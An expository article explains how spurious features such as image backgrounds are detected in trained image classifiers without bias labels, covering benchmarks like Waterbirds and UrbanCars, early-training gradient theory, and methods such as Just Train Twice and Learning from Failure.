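# Finding the main bias in a trained model without bias labels, and why several biases are hard to separate

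## What a bias is and what can be found without labels

An image classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new images. Ordinary training doesn't restrict it to the features people used to assign the labels, so it often relies on other features that happen to predict the label in those examples, such as the scenery behind an animal. Some methods try to find the strongest of these other features without anyone annotating it first, using either what the model learns early in training or the pattern of its mistakes.

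### A bird and its background

The usual example is a bird classifier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. In the training images, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right, but it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong.

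They then trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on the images in the ordinary way. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the test images weighted to match the training proportions, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. A classifier that used only the background would score zero on that combination, so the network used the bird to some extent, though the background still changed a large share of its decisions.

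The bird's appearance is the *core feature* here, meaning that it determines the label and keeps doing so when the data change. The background is a *bias*, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Bias here does not mean prejudice, though a bias can be a sensitive attribute such as gender. Other researchers write of shortcuts, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats these as names for one problem and distinguishes two origins of it. One is a correlation that exists in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, which any representative sample would show. The other is the way someone collected the data. For example, if every waterbird picture came from a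 photographer who signs his work, the signature would also predict the label. Which feature counts as core depends on the task. If the task is to classify habitats, the background is the core feature and the bird is the bias.

An example is *bias-aligned* if its bias agrees with its label in the way usual in the training data (a gull over the sea) and *bias-conflicting* if it does not (a gull in a forest). A *group* is the set of all examples that share the same label and the same value of each bias, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), the paper behind a widely used label-free method, calls the two bias-aligned groups of Waterbirds the majority groups and the two bias-conflicting ones the minority groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

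$$\min_{g}\; P\big(\hat y(x)=y \,\big|\, (x,y)\in g\big)$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the model's prediction for the image $x$ and $y$ is the true label.

*Standard training* (ERM, for empirical risk minimization) picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$, where the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, about 1.2%, show a waterbird on land, so a model can get all of them wrong and barely lower its average accuracy.

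Sagawa and colleagues' network correctly classified almost all of its training images, including those 56, and failed only on new images of the same kind. A list of the finished model's training errors would therefore be nearly empty and of little use for finding the bias. Label-free methods instead use an earlier stage of training, a deliberately weaker model, or held-out images.

Many of them also look inside the network at the *embedding*, the vector by which the network represents an input. The network's layers transform an image into this vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a linear rule then computes the label from it. If the classifier relies on the background, the vector must contain some trace of the background.

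### Why bias labels are missing

A *bias label* is a human annotation saying which value of the bias an example has, such as "water" or "land" for the background in Waterbirds. The people who built Waterbirds chose every background, so they had these labels from the start. For other datasets, someone has to add them. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, point out that annotators must first understand the bias, and that some biases, such as image classifiers' tendency to rely on surface texture, are hard to notice without careful study. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, add that annotators can be biased themselves and that privacy can rule out labels for sensitive attributes. They also argue that no realistic dataset has examples of every combination of attributes, because the number of groups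 grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For example, ten two-valued biases and two class labels give 2,048 groups.

The problem is acute in medicine because the datasets are small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) cite networks that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays to predict pneumonia. They conclude from their own experiments that annotating groups by hand is often infeasible.

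"Without labels" always means without bias labels, since all of these methods still need the ordinary class labels. A method can use bias labels in training to decide how much each example counts. Or its users can train without bias labels and then use them on a validation set (held-out images) to choose settings, such as when to stop training or how strongly to upweight difficult examples.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares methods by whether they use bias labels for training and for choosing settings. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues designed to minimize the loss of the worst group, uses them for both and reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* uses them only to choose settings and reaches 86.7%. Some methods train sample weights or model parameters on part of the validation labels,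 which blurs the distinction between the two uses.

Tsirigotis and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the accuracy of many such methods fell severely when the validation set also lacked bias labels. Delzer and Bender found that when the validation set is as skewed as the training set, it has too few bias-conflicting examples for choosing settings reliably. A worst-group accuracy reached with bias labels on the validation set is probably an optimistic estimate of what a user with no bias labels would get.

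### What a method can return instead

No method can establish from the training data alone that a feature is a bias. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains, following earlier work, that two causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. A method can find a feature that the classifier relies on, or the examples that the classifier gets wrong because of that reliance. Calling the feature spurious requires either a person's judgement or an assumption, such as that the bias is easier to learn than the core feature.

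The simplest output is a split of the examples into probably bias-aligned and probably bias-conflicting groups. *Just Train Twice* works this way. It first trains a weaker model, treats the *error set* (the examples this model gets wrong) as a stand-in for the minority groups, and gives those examples more weight when it trains the final model. A split is enough for reweighting, and a user can browse it, but it does not identify the bias. This method also cannot sort a new image without its true label, which is needed to tell whether the prediction is an error. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also object that misclassified examples may have nothing in common.

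A *proxy bias label* stands in for the missing bias label. It is usually the prediction of a *reference model*, an auxiliary model trained to rely on the bias. If the reference model classifies birds by their background, its prediction "waterbird" effectively means "water", so a landbird that it classifies as a waterbird is given the proxy label "water". Tsirigotis and colleagues treat each combination of class label and proxy label as an estimated group. They use the proxy both to correct the training of a second model and to choose its settings, so they need no human bias labels. With two classes, the proxy carries about the same information as a split. With ten digits in ten colours, it carries more, because a wrong prediction also shows which colour misled the model. The proxy can also be computed for images whose class is unknown. However, the reference model gives only one prediction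 per image, even when several biases influence it.

A *bias direction* is a vector in embedding space along which examples vary with the bias. If $z$ is an image's embedding and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then $v\cdot z$ is a single number that might be high for birds on water and low for birds on land. Jain and colleagues find such a vector for each class by fitting a linear rule that separates the images a model got right from those it got wrong. They use the embeddings of CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space. A user can then rank images by this score, look at the extremes, find the caption that best matches the direction, and pick new training images from the end associated with the model's errors.

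Once a direction is known, the user can also remove it. The simplest way is to replace $z$ with $z-(v\cdot z)\,v$, which has no component along $v$. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version to suppress directions inside a finished classifier without retraining it.

This requires the stronger assumption that the bias lies along a straight line in the embedding. Strictly speaking, Jain and colleagues extract a direction of failure. Their method also picked out beavers among aquatic mammals after they had made beavers rare in the training data, although no spurious feature was involved.

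### The test sets

Researchers test these methods on data where they already know the bias. In Waterbirds, the bias is the background. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits, and each digit has a usual colour, so shape is the core feature and colour is the bias. Nam and colleagues used versions in which 95% to 99.5% of the examples were bias-aligned. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the bias. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

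UrbanCars has two planted biases. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted a car onto a background and put an object beside it. The label is the type of car, urban (sedans, hatchbacks) or country (trucks, vans). The background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and the co-occurring object (a fire hydrant or a cow) each agree with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other within each class. The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), puts the training set at 8,000 images, which gives these expected counts:

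| Background | Object | Share of training images | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with label | agrees with label | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| conflicts | agrees | 4.75% | 380 |
| agrees | conflicts | 4.75% | 380 |
| conflicts | conflicts | 0.25% | 20 |

Each row covers two groups, one per type of car, so the smallest groups have about ten images each. With two biases, an image can be bias-aligned for the background and bias-conflicting for the object, so these terms are ambiguous unless the bias is named.

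Accuracies from different papers can't be compared directly, even on the same test set. With standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% using a ResNet-50, while Vitry and colleagues got 45.9% using the smaller ResNet-18.

### Dominant and entangled biases

The *dominant bias* is the one that most influences the model's predictions, and usually the one it learns first. How often each bias agrees with the label does not determine which is dominant. In UrbanCars, the background and the object agree with the label equally often, but the background is dominant by a modest margin. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* reports that a standard model's accuracy falls by 15.3 percentage points on images where only the background conflicts with the label, and by 11.2 points where only the object does.

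Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi write in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) that label-free methods based on training dynamics can uncover "a dominant bias direction" but cannot separate several biases at once. This is background to their own method, which trains with bias labels, so it is more a claim to examine than a result. If it is true, it matters in practice, because removing one bias can strengthen the model's reliance on another.

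"Entangled" can mean three things. In the first, two biases are tied to the same label, like the background and the object in UrbanCars. Among urban cars, the background gives no information about the object. But over the whole training set, the two match in 90.5% of images ($0.95^2+0.05^2$) because both follow the label.

Two biases can also be correlated with each other. Dwivedi and colleagues use CelebA with gender as the label and lipstick and heavy makeup as the biases. Even among women, those with heavy makeup presumably tend to wear lipstick too. Such a correlation can be strong enough for one attribute to stand in for another. In a side experiment on hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender. Worst-group accuracy over the true gender groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and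 37.8% with standard training.

Finally, the directions of two biases can overlap in embedding space, so that $v_1\cdot v_2$ is not zero and moving an embedding along one direction also moves it along the other. This overlap is a property of the network and can occur even when the biases vary independently in the data. Gender and hair length in CelebA are a likely example. Vitry and colleagues searched for the directions behind a hair-colour classifier's mistakes and found one that seemed to capture the shape and length of hair. None of their directions closely matched the gender annotation, but suppressing the ones they had identified raised worst-group accuracy over the gender groups from 43.4% to 53.8%. They interpret this as gender being spread over the face, with hair length, eyeshadow and lips each carrying part of it. They did not measure the angle between a gender direction and a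 hair-length direction, and the two attributes are also correlated in the photographs, so they are probably entangled in more than one sense. A bias direction can also overlap with the core feature, in which case removing it damages information the classifier should keep.

### The order of the procedure

The procedure assumes that one bias dominates. It first exposes that bias, either by training a reference model that relies on it or by using the classifier from early in training, when its reliance is strongest. It then derives a direction from that model's errors or from the gradients (how the loss would respond to small changes in the embedding or the parameters). Someone names the direction from its most extreme images or its best-matching captions. The user then corrects the bias by reweighting, retraining or removing the direction, and checks whether the bias-conflicting groups do better.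 A user who suspects a second bias still has to determine whether the direction represented one bias or two, and what the classifier relies on now.

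## Why the strongest bias shows early in training

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, learns useful features at different speeds. Early in training, how fast a feature is learned depends on how large it is in the input and how well it predicts the label. A strong bias can be large enough to be learned faster than a core feature that predicts the label better, and this difference is visible from the first step.

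### The first gradient step

Take a linear classifier with output $f(x)=w\cdot x$. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the sign of the output is the prediction. All the weights in $w$ start at zero, so the output is zero for every image. With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is then $-y/2$ for every example. Multiplying by the input gives the gradient for the weights, and a step of size $\eta$ against the average gradient gives

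$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

So the first update points along the average of label times input. The squared loss gives the same direction with a different constant.

Now suppose that the input has only two coordinates. The core feature has the value $m_c\,y$ and the bias has the value $m_s\,a$, where $a$ is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, and $m_c$ and $m_s$ are the magnitudes of the two features. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples is bias-aligned, the average of $y\cdot a$ is $\alpha-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha-1$. This number measures the correlation between the bias and the label. It is 0 if the background is uninformative ($\alpha=0.5$) and 0.9 if $\alpha=0.95$. The first update is therefore

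$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big(m_c,\;\; m_s(2\alpha-1)\big).$$

Each feature gains weight in proportion to its magnitude times its correlation with the label. Its contribution to the output is this weight times the feature's value, so the contribution grows with the square of the magnitude. After one step, a bias with twice the magnitude of the core feature and $\alpha=0.95$ contributes 3.6 times as much to the output as the core feature ($2^2\times 0.9$), although the core feature is the better predictor. Such a difference in magnitude is quite plausible in photographs, since changing the background from land to water changes far more pixels than changing the shape of a beak.

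Early in training, neural networks behave almost like linear models. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use this to prove a version of the same rule for a wide two-layer network. At first, a bias's contribution to the output grows with its squared magnitude times the difference between how many examples in the class have this bias value and how many in the other class have it. If the bias-aligned groups are much larger than the bias-conflicting ones, the network's output soon separates the two. When they trained a small image network on Colored MNIST, the output depended almost entirely on colour until the second pass through the data. Digits in a colour usual for some other digit formed separate clusters, one for each colour.

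### When bias-conflicting examples get worse

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) turns the comparison into a condition for when a network learns the bias first. It uses the spiked covariance model from statistics, in which a few strong directions account for the structure in the data. One direction represents the core feature, with strength $\beta_c$, and another represents the bias, with strength $\beta_s$. In the linear classifier above, these strengths are the squared magnitudes $m_c^2$ and $m_s^2$.

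The quantity to follow is the *margin*, $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. It starts at zero on average. The core feature raises every example's margin at the rate $\beta_c/2$. The bias changes it at the rate $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)/2$, upwards for bias-aligned examples and downwards for bias-conflicting ones:

$$\text{aligned: } \frac{\beta_c+\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{conflicting: } \frac{\beta_c-\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}$$

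The network learns the bias first if $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$. The rate for bias-conflicting examples is then negative, so they get worse while the rest improve.

For example, let $\alpha=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, with $\beta_s=1$ and $\beta_c=0.5$. The core feature contributes 0.25 and the bias 0.45. Bias-aligned examples initially improve at a rate of $0.25+0.45=0.70$ per unit of training time (the step size times the number of steps), while bias-conflicting ones get worse at a rate of $0.45-0.25=0.20$. The average loss still falls because 19 examples in 20 are improving. The network learns the core feature from the start, but the bias outweighs it on the bias-conflicting examples.

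This signal is temporary. As the linear classifier trains beyond its first step and learns to classify the bias-aligned examples well, their gradients shrink, and the few bias-conflicting examples contribute a growing share of the total gradient. With the numbers above, numerical integration gives a margin for the bias-conflicting examples that falls to about −0.44 at time 8, then rises back to zero by about time 30. The bias-aligned examples are classified correctly throughout. A list of errors from any point in that period would therefore contain exactly the bias-conflicting examples. A later list would be empty, as it nearly was for the fully trained Waterbirds network.

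A stronger correlation makes the period longer. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) showed in *Complexity Matters* that a bias slows learning of the core feature. Once the network has learned to use the bias as well as it can, the gradient for the core feature shrinks to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of what it would be without the correlation, which is 19% for $\alpha=0.95$ and about 4% for $\alpha=0.99$.

The theorem of Fazla and Hashemi rests on strong assumptions. It assumes an infinitely wide network, in the sense that the effect of a training step on one example on the output for another stays fixed throughout training. It also assumes that separate parameters process the core feature and the bias, which is not true of an ordinary image network. The result holds only for an initial period of training, whose length the theorem does not give. Fazla and Hashemi do relax another assumption, that each feature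 is equally strong in every example. Without it, a bias-conflicting example with a faint background or a very distinctive bird can improve from the start, so even an ideal early error set would miss some bias-conflicting examples.

They also checked the condition on a two-feature linear classifier and report that its behaviour changes where the condition predicts. However, $\beta$ in this test is a feature's magnitude, and the strength in the theorem would be its square, so the boundary should be at $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)=\beta_c^2$. The test therefore supports the general pattern better than the exact threshold. Their measurements on Waterbirds itself are more persuasive. They split images of landbirds on land into bird and background, then ran each part separately through a ResNet-50 at intervals during training. The outputs for the background alone settled much faster than those for the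 bird alone.

### Easy and hard biases

The experimental observation is older than these proofs. In 2020, Nam and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which two attributes nearly always occurred together, then swapped their roles. On Colored MNIST, for example, one network had to name the digit, with colour as the bias, and another had to name the colour, with the digit as the bias. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each kind of object usually comes with one type of image corruption. They tested the networks on images in which every combination was equally common:

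| Dataset | Target | Bias | Accuracy, biased training data | Accuracy, unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | corruption | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation is the same in both directions, but it lowers accuracy substantially in only one. Nam and colleagues called a bias "malignant" if it lowers accuracy in this way and "benign" if it does not. They concluded that a classifier learns a bias only if the bias is easier to learn than the target.

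The loss curves also differed. With a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting ones rose and then fell. The theorem predicts this pattern when its condition holds. With a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Their debiasing algorithm is based on this contrast. It trains one network to be biased and a second with emphasis on the examples where the first fails. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) also rely on the contrast in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, where they train an ordinary classifier and expect it to capture only the malignant biases.

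One weakness of the 2020 account is that it did not define "easier" independently. Nam and colleagues inferred that colour is easier than digit shape from the damage colour did, so their claim could not be used to predict which biases would be harmful in a new dataset. Later researchers have tried to measure ease, usually under the name *simplicity bias*, meaning a network's preference for simple rules (a different use of the word "bias"). There is still no general theory. In *Position*, a paper urging researchers to study how models develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that researchers in this area are still piecing together an explanation.

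### A core feature that no linear rule can use

The first-step rule compares two features that a linear classifier could use. A bird's shape is a feature that a linear classifier could not use, since no single pixel is brighter for gulls than for sparrows in general. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a very simple case of such a feature. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third value is the bias, which agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the examples, and the rest are noise.

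Neither of the first two values predicts the label by itself, so the average of label times input is zero for both. A linear classifier's first step would contain the bias but not the core feature. A two-layer network can learn XOR, though. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow one through training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they do not replace the network with a linear approximation.

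Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the bias takes the same sign as its output weight, so the two reinforce each other. In the second phase, the weight on the bias grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR feature also grow by some percentage at each step, but the bias gets an additional push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or ten for inputs with 100 values. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions on typical inputs depend entirely on the bias. The third phase takes up most of training. The bias-aligned examples now have large margins and therefore small gradients, which slows the growth of the bias and almost stops that of the XOR feature.

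The proof shows that, for large $d$, accuracy ends near 100% on bias-aligned examples and near 0% on bias-conflicting ones, even when the network has had enough data to learn XOR if the bias were absent. But the last phase requires a nearly total correlation, with the share of bias-conflicting examples shrinking towards zero as $d$ grows. The first two phases don't require this, so the early dominance of the bias is the more general part of the result.

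LaBonte and Muthukumar study a fixed share of bias-conflicting examples with simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. If the share is large enough, the network eventually learns XOR. The weight on the bias rises, overshoots and falls back, and then some neurons learn the core feature while others keep the bias. In the simplified calculation, the core feature's weight grows at a rate of $2\alpha(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. This rate is 0.28 for $\alpha=0.95$ and 0.09 for $\alpha=0.99$, so the core feature takes roughly three times as long to catch up at the stronger correlation, and the network keeps the bias in both cases.

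### The amount of data and the optimizer

Which feature a network prefers also changes with the size of the dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule is unsure or wrong. If the rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe and leaves an average of $c(p)$ bits of correction per label, the total for $N$ examples is

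$$L(p)+N\,c(p).$$

When there is little data, the first term, the length of the rule, matters most, so a short rule is best even if it is often wrong. Accuracy matters more as the amount of data grows. As an invented example, suppose a colour rule takes 200 bits to describe, a digit rule takes 2,000, and the digit rule is always right. If colour agrees with the label 95% of the time, the colour rule needs 0.286 bits of correction per label, so the digit rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 6,300 examples ($1{,}800/0.286$). If colour agrees 99% of the time, the switch comes at about 22,000 examples.

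Marty and colleagues estimated how complex each rule was from how much data a network needs to learn it, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes. The task was to tell digits below 5 from larger ones. Colour was a simple bias, and small watermarks at the edge of the image could serve as a complex one. In one set-up, networks relied on colour when data was scarce and on the digit when there was more. In another, they relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at very large ones. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations, although the networks switched gradually rather than suddenly, as the theory predicts they should. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features, but rules in real classifiers may share them.

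This account covers the size of the dataset but not when a feature appears during training. Still, a network probably doesn't learn a watermark rule in its first few passes if the rule helps only after a very large number of examples. If so, methods that rely on early training would miss the rule, and collecting more data would make the problem worse.

The order of learning also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer and faster optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model. Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix so that the update is about the same size in every direction. In simple linear networks, SGD learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed.

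Dragutinović and colleagues then trained image networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose position gave away the digit. On test images where the pixel and the digit disagreed, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel. A single pixel is a very simple feature, but its magnitude is small, so by the first-step rule SGD learns it slowly at first. When they made the pixel brighter, the ranking flipped, and the network trained with Muon was better at recognizing digits without the pixel. They did not test methods for finding biases, but a reference model trained with Muon would presumably give a less distinct early signal, because the bias and the core feature would develop together.

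### When the early signal fails

The rates from the theorem show how the signal can disappear. The first row of this table repeats the example above, and each of the others changes one or both of the strengths or the correlation:

| Case | $\alpha$ | $\beta_s$ | $\beta_c$ | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, easy bias | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Weak correlation | 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
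| Bias as hard as the core feature | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.475 | +0.025 |
| Easy core feature | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.725 | +0.275 |

The bias-conflicting examples get worse only in the first row. In the other rows they improve more slowly than the rest, but they are classified correctly from the start, so a method that collects errors would find nothing. A method that ranks examples by loss could still use the difference in loss between the two groups, but this difference is about half as large as in the first row. In real data, ordinary variation in difficulty between images could easily hide it.

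A classifier is least likely to rely on the bias when the core feature is easy to learn. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes tests of this on an artificial dataset with adjustable difficulty. When the task was easy, the classifier did not rely on the bias, even though the bias and the core feature were strongly dependent. It relied on the bias more as the task became harder, and larger models relied on it less.

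Weak correlations also seem to do limited harm. Qiu and colleagues found that a bias hardly delayed learning of the core feature until the correlation passed a threshold, after which the delay grew abruptly. When about 60% of examples were aligned with the bias, the network's representation of the bias even faded after it had learned the core feature.

A bias that is about as hard as the core feature is more troublesome. Qiu and colleagues controlled difficulty by using parities, rules that depend on whether the number of −1s among certain input values is odd or even. XOR is a parity of two values. The initial gradient for a parity shrinks by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$ with each value added to the rule, where $n$ is the length of the input, and the gradient for the bias is also multiplied by $2\alpha-1$. A bias that involves fewer values than the core feature can therefore start with a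 much larger gradient. If both involve the same number, the bias starts with a smaller gradient, because $2\alpha-1$ is less than 1 for any imperfect correlation.

They then tested two label-free methods, *Just Train Twice* and the one that Yang and colleagues built on their theorem. Both methods found the bias-conflicting examples when the bias was a much simpler parity than the core feature. Both did poorly on "staircase" functions, which networks learn piece by piece and which resemble real features more closely, and on a set of composite images with a harder bias. There the overlap between the examples found and the true bias-conflicting ones (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) stayed below 0.5. For two sets of equal size, this means they shared less than two thirds of their members. Giving more weight to the examples the methods found did not improve worst-group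 accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because their biases are much simpler than their core features. Success on Waterbirds or Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a dataset whose bias nobody chose. A bias can also do harm without giving an early signal. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, even a bias nearly as complex as the core feature considerably slowed learning of that feature, and slower learning was associated with lower accuracy when data was limited.

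## Training a model that exposes the bias

The first step of the procedure relies on the bias being learned faster than the core feature. The user trains a reference model that relies on the bias, then sorts the training examples by how the model behaves on them. Ideally, the reference model learns the bias thoroughly, barely learns the core feature, and doesn't memorize individual bias-conflicting examples. The methods below differ in how they try to produce such a model and in what they measure afterwards.

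### Stopping early and collecting the errors

*Just Train Twice* has the simplest algorithm:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the standard way, but stop after $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the error set $E$, the training examples that this network gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
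4. Train a new network on this set and keep it as the final classifier.

The final network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is the upweighting factor. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives standard training. The chosen settings were $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ on Waterbirds, and $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$ on CelebA. The stopping points are less far apart than they look, since 60 epochs on Waterbirds take about 4,500 gradient steps and a single epoch on the much larger CelebA takes about 1,270. Both runs also used a low learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights, which slow memorization.

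The paper reports how over-represented each group is in the Waterbirds error set. Combining these factors with the group sizes gives approximate counts, and from them the share of each group in the new training set:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
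| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the error set is bias-aligned. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the early network probably predicts "landbird" too often and misclassifies some easy waterbirds. The set also misses well over half of the landbirds on water. But the new training set is much better balanced than the original, and this seems to be why the method works. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86.7% to 86%), but removing the waterbirds on water lowered it to 80.7%. The error set is therefore more useful for rebalancing than for identifying the bias, since someone who browsed it would mostly see waterbirds on water.

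The main difficulty is choosing $T$. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs and fell on either side. If training stops too early, the network makes errors of every kind, and if it stops too late, the network makes hardly any. Choosing $T$ and the other settings by average validation accuracy, without bias labels, lowered the worst-group accuracy of *Just Train Twice* from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Standard training with well-chosen settings reached 72.6% and 47.2%, so a badly tuned run can be worse than no correction. A small number of bias labels can be enough for tuning, though. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

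Frequently refreshing the error set as the final network trains made results worse. Updating the set every 10 epochs gave 77.1%, against 88.6% for every 50 epochs. The final network is learning to stop using the bias, so its own errors presumably become less useful for identifying it.

### Amplifying the bias with a different loss

Learning from Failure, the algorithm of Nam and colleagues, has no stopping epoch. On each batch of examples, it updates a biased network and then a debiased network that learns from the biased network's failures.

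The biased network uses the *generalized cross-entropy* loss. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, this loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{GCE}(p)=p^{q}\;\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big).$$

The ordinary cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, which is also the limit of the new loss as $q$ goes to zero. For larger $q$, the factor $p^q$ shrinks the gradient of every example that the network predicts badly. The effect is easiest to see in the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's score for the correct label. Its size is $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $p^q(1-p)$ for the generalized loss. With $q=0.7$, the value that Nam and colleagues used:

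| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Under cross-entropy, an example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.01 produces a gradient ten times as large as one at 0.90. Under generalized cross-entropy, its gradient is less than half as large as the other's. A strong bias soon leads the network to assign low probabilities to the correct classes of bias-conflicting examples. These examples then lose most of their influence on training, so they do little to make the network learn the core feature.

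The debiased network uses cross-entropy, with each example multiplied by a *relative-difficulty weight*:

$$W=\frac{-\log p_B}{-\log p_B-\log p_D},$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the biased and debiased networks give to the correct label. Take a gull in a forest, and suppose that the biased network gives "waterbird" a probability of 5% and the debiased network gives it 60%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.51, and the weight is $3.00/3.51=0.85$. For a gull over the sea with probabilities of 99% and 80%, the losses are 0.010 and 0.223 and the weight is 0.04. The gull in the forest therefore counts about 20 times as much.

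The method depends on the special loss. On Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned examples, Learning from Failure reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for standard training. When the biased network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than standard training. That network had partly learned the digits, so its loss on an example was a poor indicator of whether the example went against the bias.

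The weight can be misleading when both losses are tiny, because it is a ratio. If an easy gull over the sea has losses of 0.010 and 0.001, its weight is 0.91, higher than that of the gull in the forest. Nam and colleagues average the losses over time to steady the weights. *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ratio with $(1-p_B)^q$, which depends only on the biased network. With $q=0.7$, the gull in the forest gets a weight of 0.96 and the gull over the sea gets 0.04. Within the same architecture, the simpler weight raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.0% on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples.

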